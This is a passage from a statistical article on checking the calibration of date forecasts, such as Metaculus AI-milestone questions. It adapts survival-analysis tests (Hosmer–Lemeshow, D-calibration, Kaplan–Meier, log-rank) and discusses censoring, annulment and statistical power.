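| V above 0.35 | 4 | 1.95 | 0.99 | 2 |
| All | 10 | 3.23 | 1.40 | 4 |

The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic for the two groups is 0.52, which gives a p-value of 0.77 under a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. So there is no sign of miscalibration.

The calendar form mixes forecasts with different horizons. Questions 2 and 8 fall in the same group because both have a V of 0.30, but one forecast covers four years and the other six months. A forecaster who expects events too early over short periods and too late over long ones could still pass the check. The fixed horizon separates short periods from long ones but discards recent questions. For example, a ten-year horizon would exclude every forecast made since July 2016.

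Guffey warns against the easy mistake of grouping cases by their predicted probability at their own event or censoring time. For forecasting questions, this means sorting by U if the question has resolved and by V if it has not. Since U is at most V, resolved questions would move into the lower groups. In the example, question 3 would drop from 0.40 to 0.22, and the group below 0.35 would have three events where 1.09 were apparently expected. This sorting alone would make the forecasts look much too late.

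### Why advance forecasts keep all their degrees of freedom

Software usually compares the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic with a chi-squared distribution that has two fewer degrees of freedom than there are groups. Hosmer and Lemeshow designed the test to check a logistic regression on the data used to fit it. Fitting pulls the predictions towards the outcomes, so the differences between them are smaller than they would be on new data. According to *A Generalized Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test for a Family of Generalized Linear Models* (2020), Hosmer and Lemeshow derived a more complicated distribution from theory and used simulations to arrive at subtracting two.

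A forecast written down in advance has not been fitted to the outcomes, so the test has one degree of freedom for each group. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) uses ten degrees of freedom for ten groups of such forecasts, and in its simulations the test rejected correct models 4 percent of the time, close to the intended 5. With eight degrees of freedom, the test would reject correct forecasts about 11 percent of the time in large samples. With two groups, as in the example, subtracting two would leave zero degrees of freedom, and the test could not be run.

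Published results do not always make clear how many degrees of freedom apply. Haider and colleagues subtract two from the number of groups when every outcome is known and one when some patients are censored. Their worked example has ten groups and reports a statistic of 5.99 with a p-value of 0.741, which matches nine degrees of freedom. With eight, the p-value would be 0.65.

The usual correction also fails for many fitted models. *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2026) examines penalised regressions, which pull their estimates towards zero. When cross-validation chose the strength of the penalty, a common form of the test rejected correct models almost every time. The same caution applies to adjusting a forecaster's probabilities using past questions and then testing the adjusted probabilities on those questions.

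### An exact test for a small set

With ten questions, there is no need for a chi-squared approximation. If the events are independent, the number that happen by t* follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, the distribution of a sum of yes-or-no outcomes with different probabilities. It takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The evaluator starts with no questions and a probability of 1 for zero events, then adds the questions one at a time. After adding a question with probability p, the chance of k events is

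P_new(k) = (1 − p) × P_old(k) + p × P_old(k − 1).

The ten values of V give the following distribution.

| Events by 1 July 2026 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.5% | 8.6% | 20.8% | 28.0% | 23.2% | 12.4% | 4.3% | 1.1% |

This is where the 41 percent chance of four or more events mentioned earlier comes from. A normal approximation with the same mean and standard deviation gives 29 percent if the evaluator doesn't correct for events coming in whole numbers. The table also shows what it takes to reject calibration at the 5 percent level. An evaluator who suspects that events are happening sooner than forecast needs to see at least seven of the ten happen, and one who suspects that they are happening later needs to see none happen.

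The p-value for the grouped comparison can also be computed exactly. Of the 35 possible combinations of counts in the two groups, only one (one event in the lower group and two in the upper) is closer to expectation than the observed counts. That combination has a probability of 15 percent, so the exact p-value is 0.85, compared with 0.77 from the chi-squared table.

When there are too many questions or groups to list every combination, the evaluator can simulate the statistic instead, as with D-calibration. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) uses 199 sets of outcomes drawn at random from the forecast probabilities. This gives a valid test for any number of cases when those probabilities are fixed in advance.

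### Forecasts too recent for the horizon

Discarding recent forecasts can lose a lot of information. Suppose a forecaster gave each of 20 events a 30 percent chance of happening within two years. Three happen in the first year. Seven others have been observed for only a year, so they drop out at that point. Of the remaining ten, two happen in the second year. Dividing the five events that happened by all 20 gives 25 percent, but that treats the seven with unknown outcomes as if they did not happen.

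The Nam–D'Agostino version of the test uses a Kaplan–Meier estimate within each group instead of the raw count. Here the estimated probability of no event within two years is 17/20 × 8/10 = 0.68, so the estimated share that happened is 32 percent, close to the forecast.

However, this version still divides by p̄(1 − p̄)/n, the variance that would apply if all 20 outcomes were known. In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.10, while Greenwood's formula, which allows for the questions that dropped out, gives 0.125. Too small a standard error should make correct forecasts fail the test too often. But when Demler, Paynter and Cook (2018) compared two fitted models across risk categories in *Reclassification calibration test for censored survival data*, the uncorrected test became too conservative as censoring increased. The test's stated error rate is therefore unreliable when many outcomes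 are missing.

The Greenwood–Nam–D'Agostino test, which Demler and colleagues recommend, replaces the denominator with Greenwood's variance:

χ² = Σ (KMⱼ − p̄ⱼ)² / Var(KMⱼ),

where KMⱼ is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of events in group j that happened by t*. In their simulations of 1,000 to 10,000 people, with up to half of them censored, the corrected test kept false rejections within the intended 5 percent. They use one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups, for models fitted to the data. For forecasts made in advance, the argument above again points to the full number.

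Greenwood's formula can understate the variance by as much as a quarter in small groups, so Demler and colleagues merge any group with fewer than five events into a neighbouring group. If a group has no events, its estimated variance is zero and the statistic cannot be computed. The ten invented questions have four events in total, too few for even one group under this rule.

Inverse-probability weights are another way to use young forecasts. Fewer questions are still under observation late in the period, so late events are less likely to be seen, and each one seen counts for more. In the example, observation continued past the first year for 10 of the 17 questions still unresolved. The two second-year events therefore each get a weight of 17/10, or 1.7, while the three first-year events each get a weight of 1. The weights add up to 6.4, which is again 32 percent of the 20 questions. Van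 Klaveren, Austin and colleagues (2026) note in *Locally Estimated Scatterplot Smoothing for Censored Survival Data* that the Kaplan–Meier estimate can always be written in this form.

The weights become unstable when few cases have long follow-up. In breast cancer data with 85 percent of patients censored, Ghawami found that weighting reduced the effective sample size to between 52 and 68 percent of the actual sample size. The basic weights also assume that every question is equally likely to remain under observation. If a platform added its most speculative questions recently, those questions have shorter follow-up, and the evaluator needs weights that depend on the forecast probability. Van Klaveren and colleagues estimate such weights with a separate model of censoring.

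For most sets of forecasting questions, the calendar form is easier. It needs no weights or Kaplan–Meier estimates because no outcome is missing.

### Passing one test and failing the other

Neither D-calibration nor 1-calibration implies the other, though both sort probabilities into groups and compare counts. Haider and colleagues prove this with two imaginary sets of eight patients. The table adapts their example to forecasts by two people, Ana and Ben, about eight events each, all of which eventually happened. The values of U are invented to fit the original pattern.

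| Forecaster | Chance given to "within two years" | Happened within two years | Transformed dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25% | 1 of 4 | 0.15, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 |
| Ana | 75% | 3 of 4 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.85 |
| Ben | 25% | 2 of 4 | 0.06, 0.19, 0.31, 0.44 |
| Ben | 75% | 2 of 4 | 0.56, 0.69, 0.81, 0.94 |

Ana's two-year probabilities are exactly right, but she fails D-calibration because seven of her eight events came after the median of their forecast. She expected events too early, though her curves happened to be correct at two years, when they were checked.

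Ben's transformed dates are spread as evenly as eight values can be, so he passes D-calibration. But by two years, half of the events he had given a 25 percent chance had happened, and so had half of those he had given 75 percent, so his probabilities did not separate likely events from unlikely ones. Comparing total counts does not reveal this either, because he expected four events and four happened.

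With only eight questions, either failure could be bad luck. In the same proportions among 80 questions, each would have a p-value below 0.00001.

The two tests can also give different results for real models. In Haider and colleagues' medical datasets, a regularised Cox model for glioma patients passed D-calibration but failed 1-calibration at all five times they checked. For glioblastoma, a Weibull model failed D-calibration but passed 1-calibration at two of the five times.

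Ben's errors are visible at two years because they vary with his probabilities. The opposite errors on mathematics and robotics in the earlier example would still cancel if both fields had the same range of probabilities. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* found that the Hosmer–Lemeshow test detected the error in 99 percent of simulated datasets when every risk was wrong in the same direction, but in 56 percent when the error depended on a combination of two characteristics.

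A second forecaster can help to expose such errors. Demler and colleagues group cases by the predictions of two models at once and check each model within those groups. Their data come from the Women's Health Study, which followed 27,464 women for about ten years. One model of cardiovascular risk left out smoking and the other included it. The first put 367 women below 5 percent whom the second put between 5 and 7.5 percent. Of these women, 21 had an event, or 5.7 percent, which favours the second model. (Some women left the study early, so the true share is probably a little higher.)

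In simulations where the model lacked an important predictor, this cross-classified test reached 80 percent power in cases where the ordinary Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected the flawed model only 5 percent of the time, no more often than it would reject a correct one. The same method could compare two forecasters who answered the same AI questions, starting with the questions where they disagreed most.

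### An audit of cancer models

Ghawami's April 2026 audit is a large application of 1-calibration to models that predict cancer survival from tissue images and genetic data, and it also shows the need for caution with small samples. Ghawami ran 290 tests, each at the median time of death in one test group of patients. After a correction for multiple testing, 166 of them rejected calibration.

Ghawami also ran the test on correct models. With 15 to 37 deaths in a test group, it rejected them 17 to 21 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. At 20 percent, about 58 of the 290 tests would have rejected even if every model had been correct. The actual number is nearly three times that, so many of the models must be miscalibrated. But a single rejection from a group that small is weak evidence against the model.

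A likely cause is that ten groups are too many for so few deaths. With 15 deaths, the average is only 1.5 per group. Guffey cites a simulation-based rule for a closely related test, which allows one group for every 40 events, with at least two groups and at most ten. By that rule, each of these test groups should have been divided into only two groups.

Passed tests were also hard to interpret. For endometrial cancer, only 5 of 55 tests rejected calibration, but each test group had about 15 deaths, so Ghawami could not tell whether the models were well calibrated or the tests lacked power. Calibration and ranking differed most for brain tumours, where 42 of 55 tests rejected calibration even though the models ranked those patients more accurately than any others.

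Of the 290 tests, 275 used survival curves that Ghawami had reconstructed from the models' risk scores, and the reconstruction may have added its own errors. The other 15 used curves that the models produced directly, and 12 of those tests rejected calibration.

A two-parameter adjustment, fitted on other patients, reduced the failures among these 15 tests from 14 to 6 (before correction for multiple testing). It left the ranking of patients unchanged. Ghawami fitted and tested it at the same time point, so the adjustment may not have improved the rest of the curve.

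### Smoothed curves and reliability diagrams

Like those of the interval tests, the results of grouped tests depend on where the boundaries lie. In an example from the documentation of the R package *survival.calib*, testing the same predictions for 5,874 people gives a p-value of 0.142 with ten groups and 0.162 with 43. That difference is too small to matter, but with a few dozen questions, moving one event across a boundary can change the conclusion. *A Calibration Metric for Risk Scores with Survival Data* (Yadlowsky, Basu and Tian, 2019) avoids the problem by estimating the average size of the calibration error, with a confidence interval.

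Another option is to plot a smooth curve of the share of events that happened against the forecast probability. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the curve lies on the diagonal. Van Klaveren and colleagues use local regression, which estimates the height of the curve at each probability mainly from cases with similar probabilities. Events before t* are given the inverse-probability weights described above, and cases without an observed event count as zero. A wide smoothing window gives a stable curve that may miss local errors, while a narrow one follows the data more closely, including its noise.

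They tested the method on 2,000 simulated samples of 1,800 patients, with a 50 percent chance of censoring within ten years. Even when the true curve bent away from the diagonal, the average error was 0.004, although the estimates were worse for patients at the highest predicted risk. Few forecasting platforms have 1,800 comparable questions, and with only ten, the curve's shape would depend mostly on the smoothing window.

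*A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) checks calibration with a fitted curve instead of groups. It splits the cases at random and uses one part to fit a curve that never falls as the forecast probability rises. It then divides the probability that this curve gives to the outcomes in the other part by the probability that the original forecasts gave them. If the forecasts are correct, this ratio averages 1, so the chance that it reaches 20 or more is at most 1 in 20. Averaging the ratio over many random splits keeps that guarantee and makes the result depend less on any one split.

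The reliability diagrams of Taggart and colleagues compare dates at a fixed probability, instead of probabilities at a fixed date. For the lower quartile, the horizontal axis shows the forecast time and the vertical axis shows the time by which a quarter of the events with that forecast had happened. A missing event date does little harm, because a quartile depends only on the order of the events, and an event that has not happened by the cut-off comes after all those that have.

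Taggart and colleagues tried this on daily forecasts of when the wind in Botany Bay, Sydney, would first exceed 15 knots during an 18-hour period. In the 2023 data, when the forecast time was eight hours, the quartiles of the actual times were about 5.9 and 7.7 hours, so the wind usually exceeded 15 knots earlier than forecast. They used the 2023 curves to convert the 2024 forecasts into intervals between the quartiles. The average interval score, which penalises wide intervals and misses, fell from 6.02 to 2.66 hours. They note that this worked because the wind exceeded the threshold on 73 percent of days, and that rarer events would need more data.

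Fixing a probability also gives a simple check for a small set of questions. In the invented data, seven questions have a V of at least 0.25, so for each of them, the date by which the forecast gave the event a 25 percent chance of happening has arrived. Three of the seven events had happened by their dates, compared with an expected 1.75. Correct forecasts would produce three or more about 24 percent of the time.

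### Choosing the time before looking

Conclusions can change a great deal with t*. Haider and colleagues tested their models at five points, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of each dataset's survival times. Their preferred model, multi-task logistic regression, passed on all eight datasets at the second point but on only three at the fourth. Someone who reported only one point could have presented the model as calibrated on all the datasets or as miscalibrated on most of them. Early points also tend to be easier to pass, because fewer events have happened by then and the test is less able to detect miscalibration.

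Which forecaster scores better can also depend on the time chosen. In the product-failure simulation of Taggart and colleagues, OptimisticOmar knows as much as HighInfoHannah but expects the last stage before failure to take three times as long as it does. ModInfoMuli knows less but doesn't make this error. On the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, Omar does better than Muli for times up to about 6.5 months and worse for times beyond seven months.

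As with the pointwise limits on the Kaplan–Meier curve, an evaluator who tests several time points and reports the worst result will reject too many calibrated forecasters. With five time points, each tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false rejection can be as high as 25 percent. Testing each at the 1 percent level keeps that chance at or below 5 percent.

The evaluator should fix the evaluation date, the horizon and the group boundaries before checking which events have happened. With the ten invented forecasts, the one-sided p-value would be 0.054 if six events had happened and 0.011 if seven had. If a seventh event looked imminent, an evaluator could turn a pass into a clear failure by waiting a few days, even though the forecast probabilities would hardly change in that time.

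## When stopping times, impossible events and platform limits break the tests

Fixing the evaluation date in advance also secures an assumption behind all the tests so far, that censoring is independent.

### What independent censoring requires

Let X stand for everything the forecaster knew when making the forecast. Censoring is independent if, for every time t,

P(T > t | C, X) = P(T > t | X).

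For someone who already has the forecaster's information, learning when observation stops must not change the probability of any event date. If the forecast is correct, the right-hand side is 1 − F(t), so U is uniform whatever the value of V.

*Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate survival models, uses this definition. It reserves the term "random censoring" for the stricter case in which T and C are independent even without conditioning on X. The platform in the earlier example, which added its hardest questions last, violates only the stricter condition.

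Qi and colleagues point out that D-calibration needs the assumption when it spreads an unresolved question over the remaining bins. If observation stopped because the event had started to look unlikely, the true U is probably much higher than the spreading rule assumes.

The recorded data generally cannot show whether censoring is independent, because checking this would require the missing dates. But a forecast evaluator usually knows why observation stopped, whereas a hospital often doesn't. If the evaluation date is fixed in advance, C is known on the day of the forecast and is therefore part of X, so the independence condition holds automatically.

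Some kinds of evaluation can be biased even with a fixed date. In a simulation in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026), a predictor that used only the date of each record scored 0.745 at ranking cases by five-year risk, although the date had no effect on the risk. Guessing would score 0.5. Surprisingly-early bias in the recent records caused the higher score. The calibration tests avoid this bias by accounting for each question's V.

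### Evaluating after a burst of resolutions

People often take an interest in a forecaster's record just after several events have happened. Suppose the forecasts for a large pool of questions are correct and imply an average of one resolution per quarter. An evaluator runs the tests at the end of the first quarter with three or more resolutions. About 8 percent of quarters meet that condition, so even a perfect forecaster has about a 50 percent chance of triggering an evaluation within two years.

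If the burst comes in the fourth quarter, an average of 5.7 events will have happened when the forecasts implied 4, so the forecasts will seem to put events too late. The excess is smaller the later the burst comes, because the quarters before it average only 0.8 events each. It disappears if the burst comes after about three years, and later bursts leave a small deficit. Early and late bursts would cancel out over many repetitions, but an evaluator sees only one burst.

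Waiting for a set number of events also biases the ratio of events seen to events expected. If the evaluator always stops at the fourth resolution, this ratio averages 1.33 for correct forecasts, although the difference between the two counts still averages zero. Stopping at the first striking result is worse. An evaluator who recalculates the one-sided Poisson test after each of the first five resolutions, and stops as soon as p falls below 5 percent, will reject correct forecasts about 14 percent of the time. A yearly evaluation on a set date, published whatever the result, avoids both problems.

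### Annulled questions

Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question failed to allow for them, such as when one of its assumptions proves false. It does not score annulled questions. Leaving them out doesn't bias a calibration check if the fault is unrelated to the event's chances, as with a badly worded criterion. But a false assumption often makes the event less likely too. For example, a question about a company's next product may lose its meaning when the company closes.

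Suppose 100 questions have identical, correct forecasts, and V is 0.5 on the evaluation date. By the time F reaches 0.2, 20 events have happened. News then reveals that 40 of the remaining 80 events cannot happen before the evaluation date. The next 30 events all come from the other 40 questions. The total is 50, as forecast, but the platform has annulled the 40 questions whose events the news ruled out.

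| Treatment of the 40 annulled questions | Kaplan–Meier share happened by 0.5 | Events seen | Events expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| observe until the evaluation date | 50% | 50 | 50.0 |
| stop observing at annulment | 80% | 50 | 31.2 |
| remove from the data | 83% | 50 | 22.3 |

Both wrong treatments make correct forecasts look far too late. If observation stops at annulment, D-calibration with five bins gives a p-value of 0.07. The forecasts would narrowly pass because the spreading rule hides much of the distortion. Removing questions whose events look imminent would instead make correct forecasts look too early.

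The remedy is to keep annulled questions in the data until the evaluation date, if the evaluator can still tell whether the event happened. Metaculus warns against questions that can realistically end only in "Yes" or annulment. If the evaluator drops the annulled ones, the event will have happened in every such question that remains.

Annulment is correct for conditional questions. For example, Metaculus may ask two questions about an event, one on its chance if a law passes and one on its chance if the law doesn't pass. It then annuls the question whose condition turns out to be false, because a forecast that applies only if the law passes can't be tested if the law fails, and vice versa.

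### Questions added after the event

To avoid waiting for new events, researchers who test language models sometimes write questions about events that have already happened and ask what the model would have predicted beforehand. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that questions written from news reports lean towards things that happened, since the news seldom covers uninteresting non-events. In one dataset made this way, even weak classifiers answered more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Some researchers add altered copies of the questions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues found that many of these altered questions were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

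For date forecasts, this selection makes events look early. The ten invented questions had four events, and their forecasts expected 3.17. Adding five questions written after their events happened, each with a V of 0.4, raises the totals to 9 observed and about 4.3 expected, and the one-sided Poisson p-value falls from 0.39 to 0.03. This happens even if the five forecasts are correct, because each added question brings one certain event but, on average, only 0.23 expected events.

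The opposite error arises when an evaluator collects old forecasts but includes only events that have not happened yet. The evaluator would have excluded any question whose event had already happened, so each question's expected count should start from the day it joined the pool. If F was 0.3 on that day and is 0.5 at the evaluation, the question contributes ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34 expected events. Counting from the forecast date would give 0.69 and make the forecasts look too early.

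### Experiments with dependent censoring

Researchers measure the harm from dependent censoring in simulations, where they know every event date. Lillelund and colleagues fitted the same kind of survival model to simulated data under random, independent and dependent censoring, with 68 to 75 percent of cases censored. In the dependent runs, they set the rank correlation between event and censoring times (Kendall's tau) to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and repeated each setting 100 times.

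The average squared error of the model's probabilities, measured against the true dates, rose from 0.084 under independent censoring to 0.245 under the strongest dependence. Estimates from the censored data became increasingly biased and sometimes showed improvement when the model was getting worse. Part of the deterioration came from fitting the model to dependently censored data. A forecaster who relied on judgement would avoid that problem, but the bias in the evaluation would still affect them.

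In these simulations, the cases that dropped out early tended to be those whose events would have happened soon. A Kaplan–Meier curve would therefore place events too late, which is the reverse of the error from annulling unlikely questions. The experiment measured ranking and squared error, not calibration. Lillelund and colleagues describe D-calibration as biased under dependent censoring, but they base this on the test's assumptions, not on these results.

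*When Can We Trust Survival Model Evaluation?*, a broader study that Bahrini, Razakarivony and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, does include D-calibration. They took five public medical datasets and imposed three forms of censoring: a common end date, random drop-out, and drop-out that depended on patients' characteristics. They censored 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of cases and compared seven models' results with those from the full event dates.

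The share of censored cases distorted the results more than the form of censoring did, and calibration could look better than it was. D-calibration was among the least reliable measures for ranking the models, especially when drop-out was random or depended on the cases' characteristics. In all three forms, censoring was independent of the event date once the characteristics were known, so the study did not test anything like annulling questions as their events become unlikely. Its results suggest that an evaluator should report the share of unresolved questions even when the evaluation date was fixed properly.

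*Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2026) presents one correction for dependent censoring. It models the link between event and censoring times with a copula, a function that joins two distributions. Across 12 datasets, this reduced the error in estimating the Brier score by a modest 12 to 16 percent on average compared with the usual weights. The evaluator also has to choose a form for the copula, which the data usually can't confirm. For forecasting questions, it is easier to keep the annulled questions and fix the date.

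### Forecasts that allow for "never"

Some events may never happen. A forecaster might give a 70 percent chance that somebody will eventually disprove a conjecture, which could be true. F then levels off at 0.7, so no resolved question with this forecast can have a U above 0.7, however long we wait.

The range from 0.7 to 1 can represent "never". If the forecast is correct, the event happens with probability 0.7, and in that case U is uniform on 0 to 0.7. With probability 0.3 the event never happens, and the evaluator draws a value at random between 0.7 and 1. The combined values are uniform on 0 to 1.

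The tests need no change while a question is unresolved. V can approach 0.7 but not exceed it, so the question's expected events never exceed −ln 0.3, or 1.20. If V is 0.4, D-calibration spreads the question's weight evenly from 0.4 to 1, with half on later dates and half on "never".

Suppose somebody proves the conjecture when F is 0.3, which rules out a disproof, and the evaluation comes when F is 0.5. The right value to use is V, which is 0.5 and adds 0.69 expected events, because the test depends only on the event not having happened by the evaluation date. Stopping at 0.3 adds 0.36, which repeats the annulment error and makes forecasts look too late. Moving the question straight to the "never" stretch, at 0.7, adds 1.20 and makes forecasts look too early, because other unresolved questions count only up to the evaluation date.

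The "never" stretch becomes useful once the evaluator knows how every question ended. Suppose 100 forecasts all level off at 0.7, and 60 events happen while 40 become impossible. With one bin for "happened" and one for "never", Pearson's statistic is 4.76 and p is 0.03. If the 60 dates are evenly spread and the evaluator uses ten equal bins, the statistic is still 4.76 but p is 0.85. The evaluator therefore needs to test the 70 percent separately.

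Alberge and colleagues, in *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks*, treat a related problem in which a patient can die of one of several causes. The forecast for each cause k levels off below 1, at Fₖ(∞), the total probability of dying from that cause. They divide by this limit, and among patients who die of cause k, the ratio

Fₖ(T) / Fₖ(∞)

is uniform on 0 to 1 if the forecasts are correct. A proof and a disproof of a conjecture are competing outcomes in the same sense.

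The ratio separates an event's timing from the chance that it happens at all. If F levels off at 0.2 and the event comes at U = 0.15, the ratio is 0.75, which is rather late for an event that did happen. Without the division, 0.15 would look early. But the ratios alone don't show that only 60 events happened when the forecasts implied 70. Alberge and colleagues account for this by dividing the number of events with ratios up to each value by the total the forecasts implied, so the final value in this example is 60/70, or 0.86, instead of 1.

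For unresolved cases, they divide the weight among the causes in proportion to the remaining forecast probabilities. If "never" counts as an outcome, a question with a V of 0.4 and a limit of 0.7 again puts half its weight on the event. The two methods therefore treat unresolved questions the same way but differ in how they place resolved ones.

The ordinary D-calibration test can give wrong results when applied to one cause at a time. Alberge and colleagues tried it on breast cancer data with a standard estimator that gives the right overall probabilities in large samples. The test accepted the estimator for deaths from breast cancer but usually rejected it for deaths from other causes.

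### Open and closed bounds

A date question on Metaculus covers a fixed range. If the upper bound is open, forecasters can put probability beyond it but cannot say how that probability is distributed. A question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly resolved as later than its upper bound, 29 March 2022. In the Millennium problem forecast, the 7.3 percent for dates after January 2070 does not distinguish between 2071, 2500 and never.

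An evaluation before the bound needs F only up to the evaluation date, so the missing shape of F beyond the bound does not matter. After the bound, the evaluator should treat every question as if observation had stopped at the bound. If F is 0.8 at the bound, an event that happens a year later counts as unresolved at 0.8. Recording it as U = 0.8 or U = 1 would pile up values at a single point, and extending the curve beyond the bound would test the evaluator's guess instead of the forecast. Stopping at the bound satisfies independent censoring because the platform sets the bound in advance.

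Taggart and colleagues handle their flood forecasts in the same way. In more than 81 percent of the 665 forecast times they studied, the river did not reach the minor flood level within the 168 hours covered. In more than 87 percent, they could not construct a complete distribution from one of the two systems, because the river stayed below that level in some of its simulations. Their scores use F only up to the horizon, so they remain valid even when the flood might never happen.

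Closed bounds are more harmful because they force the forecaster to put all the probability inside the range. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80 percent chance of happening by the bound and scales the curve up to reach 100 percent. A true V of 0.4 becomes 0.5. Among 100 such questions, 40 events happen where the reported forecasts implied 50, so an honest forecaster seems to expect events too early. If an event has not happened by the bound, V is 1 and its expected number of events, −ln(1 − V), is infinite, so a single such question breaks the log-rank test. Metaculus recommends closed bounds only when an outcome outside the range is impossible, which is rarely true of a technological milestone.

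### A few quantiles instead of a curve

Other platforms collect probabilities for a few periods. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes a question on when a Russia-Ukraine ceasefire or peace agreement would take effect, with an option for each quarter of 2025 and another for "Not before 2026". About two weeks before the end of 2025, the consensus was 2 percent for the last quarter and 98 percent for "Not before 2026". These options give F exactly at the end of each quarter but not in between, so an evaluation at the end of a quarter needs no interpolation.

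Forecasts given as quantiles are harder to align, because different questions reach their quantiles on different dates. Suppose 100 forecasts each give a lower quartile, a median and an upper quartile, and the evaluation date falls between the lower quartile and the median for every forecast. Forty events have happened, 25 before the lower quartile and 15 after it. If an evaluator stops observing the 60 unresolved questions at the lower quartile but counts the 15 later events, only those 15 questions are at risk after that point. All 15 have an event, so the Kaplan–Meier curve implies that 100 percent of events happen by the median.

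The evaluator should instead stop observing all 75 questions that had no event by the lower quartile. This discards 15 known events but gives the correct estimate of 25 percent at the lower quartile.

Interpolating between quantiles keeps more of the data and often does little harm. If the lower quartile is at 2 years and the median at 5, a straight line puts F at 0.417 after 4 years, while a constant hazard puts it at 0.428. The choice of curve matters much more below the first quantile. If the lower quartile is at 8 years, the median is at 16, and the forecast is evaluated after 1 year, a constant hazard up to the lower quartile gives a V of 0.035. A log-normal curve through both quantiles, a common choice for waiting times, gives 0.0035.

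For 100 such questions, the first curve implies 3.5 events and the second 0.35. If three events happen, the result is consistent with the first curve but has a one-sided p-value of 0.006 under the second, even though the forecaster gave the same two numbers in both cases. All recent long-range forecasts have this problem, because only the earliest part of their curves can be tested. A platform can avoid it by asking forecasters for the probability that the event happens by the first planned evaluation date, as well as the quantiles.

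## How much a few resolved AI questions can show

A test can miss a large error if few events have happened, even with a fixed evaluation date and forecasts that cover it. Power is the probability that a test detects an error of a given size. For date forecasts, power depends on the number of events, so extra questions help only if they produce more events.

### Events needed to detect an error

Suppose the true hazard of every event is r times the forecast hazard. If hazards are constant and r is 2, events take half as long as forecast on average, so a forecast median of ten years should have been five. If r is below 1, events come later than forecast.

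Let D be the number of events seen and E the number expected, as in the one-sample log-rank test. Leaving out terms that don't depend on r, the log-likelihood is

D ln r − rE.

Each event adds ln r to the log-likelihood, and the time that questions spent under observation contributes −rE. The log-likelihood is largest at r = D/E, where D is the number of events seen and E is the number expected. Its curvature there with respect to ln r is D, so the standard error of ln r is about 1/√D. The standard error therefore depends on the number of events, not the number of questions. Twenty questions with even odds of resolving supply about ten events, compared with about one from a thousand questions that each had a 0.1 percent chance.

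A two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects when ln(D/E) is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reject 80 percent of the time, the true value of ln r has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. Setting the size of ln r equal to 2.8/√D and solving for D gives

D = 7.84 / (ln r)².

| True hazard divided by forecast hazard | Events needed, approximately |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 236 |
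| 1.5 | 48 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 |

The same numbers apply when the true hazard is lower than the forecast one, for example half of it. The ten invented questions had four events, enough to detect only a fourfold error.

The formula is rough at small counts. Suppose r = 2 and there are many questions, each with a small V, so the number of events is close to Poisson. If the forecasts imply 8 events, 16 happen on average. The test allows 2.5 percent in the upper tail. Correct forecasts would produce 15 or more events 1.7 percent of the time and 14 or more 3.4 percent of the time, so the test rejects at 15 or more. With a true mean of 16, the count reaches 15 only 63 percent of the time. Power first passes 80 percent when the forecasts imply about 12 events and 24 happen on average.

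If events arrive at half the forecast rate instead, detecting the error requires forecasts that imply about 25 events, of which 12 or 13 happen. The formula's 16 lies between these cases. When events come early, the exact power to detect a threefold error with seven events on average is 55 percent, so the last row of the table is optimistic in that case.

### Choosing a test for a small set

If every hazard is wrong by the same factor, dividing the scale into intervals adds degrees of freedom but no evidence. Under the standard chi-squared approximation, a test of the total needs about 16 events to detect a twofold error, while A-calibration needs about 20 with two intervals, 27 with five and 34 with ten.

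When none of the events has happened, five even-odds questions are enough for the total to reach a one-sided p-value below 0.05. D-calibration with ten bins needed 17 questions, and A-calibration with ten cells needed 27.

For a small set, the exact Poisson-binomial test of the number of events by the evaluation date is a good place to start. It ignores when the events happened, but that costs little if most questions are unresolved. Compared with the exact date, a yes-or-no outcome keeps a fraction

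(1 − V)(ln(1 − V))² / V²

of the information about r. That is 96 percent when V is 0.5 and 65 percent when V is 0.9. The log-rank total is therefore worth using mainly for old forecasts that gave their events a high chance of happening by now.

An evaluator who suspects that the forecasts are too narrow or too wide still needs two or three intervals and more events to check. A Kaplan–Meier curve is still useful for showing where the events fell, provided the evaluator also shows how few questions remain at risk towards its end.

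### The 41 Metaculus date questions

The 2021 review in which six of seven resolved AI questions came early covered 41 date questions in all. To allow for the selection effect, the reviewer also checked what probability the Metaculus community had given to each event happening by the time of the review.

| Forecast chance of happening by the review | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| below 25% | 30 | 3 |
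| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| at least 75% | 5 | 2 |

The community's probabilities add up to between 5.75 and 16 expected events, depending on where each probability fell within its band, and seven events happened. If every probability was in the middle of its band, the expected number was 10.9, and seven or fewer would happen about 6 percent of the time. On the resolved questions alone, the community seemed to expect events too late. With the unresolved questions included, its forecasts look either about right or too early.

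The log-rank total gives a similar answer. If we take the lowest probability in each band, the forecasts implied 6.7 events, and the ratio of observed to expected events is 1.05 (95 percent interval 0.42 to 2.15). If we take the middle of each band, they implied 14.8 events, and the ratio is 0.47 (0.19 to 0.98). The bands are too wide to show which ratio is closer to the truth. Of the seven events, five came before the lower quartile of their forecast, one came between the lower quartile and the median, and one came after the median.

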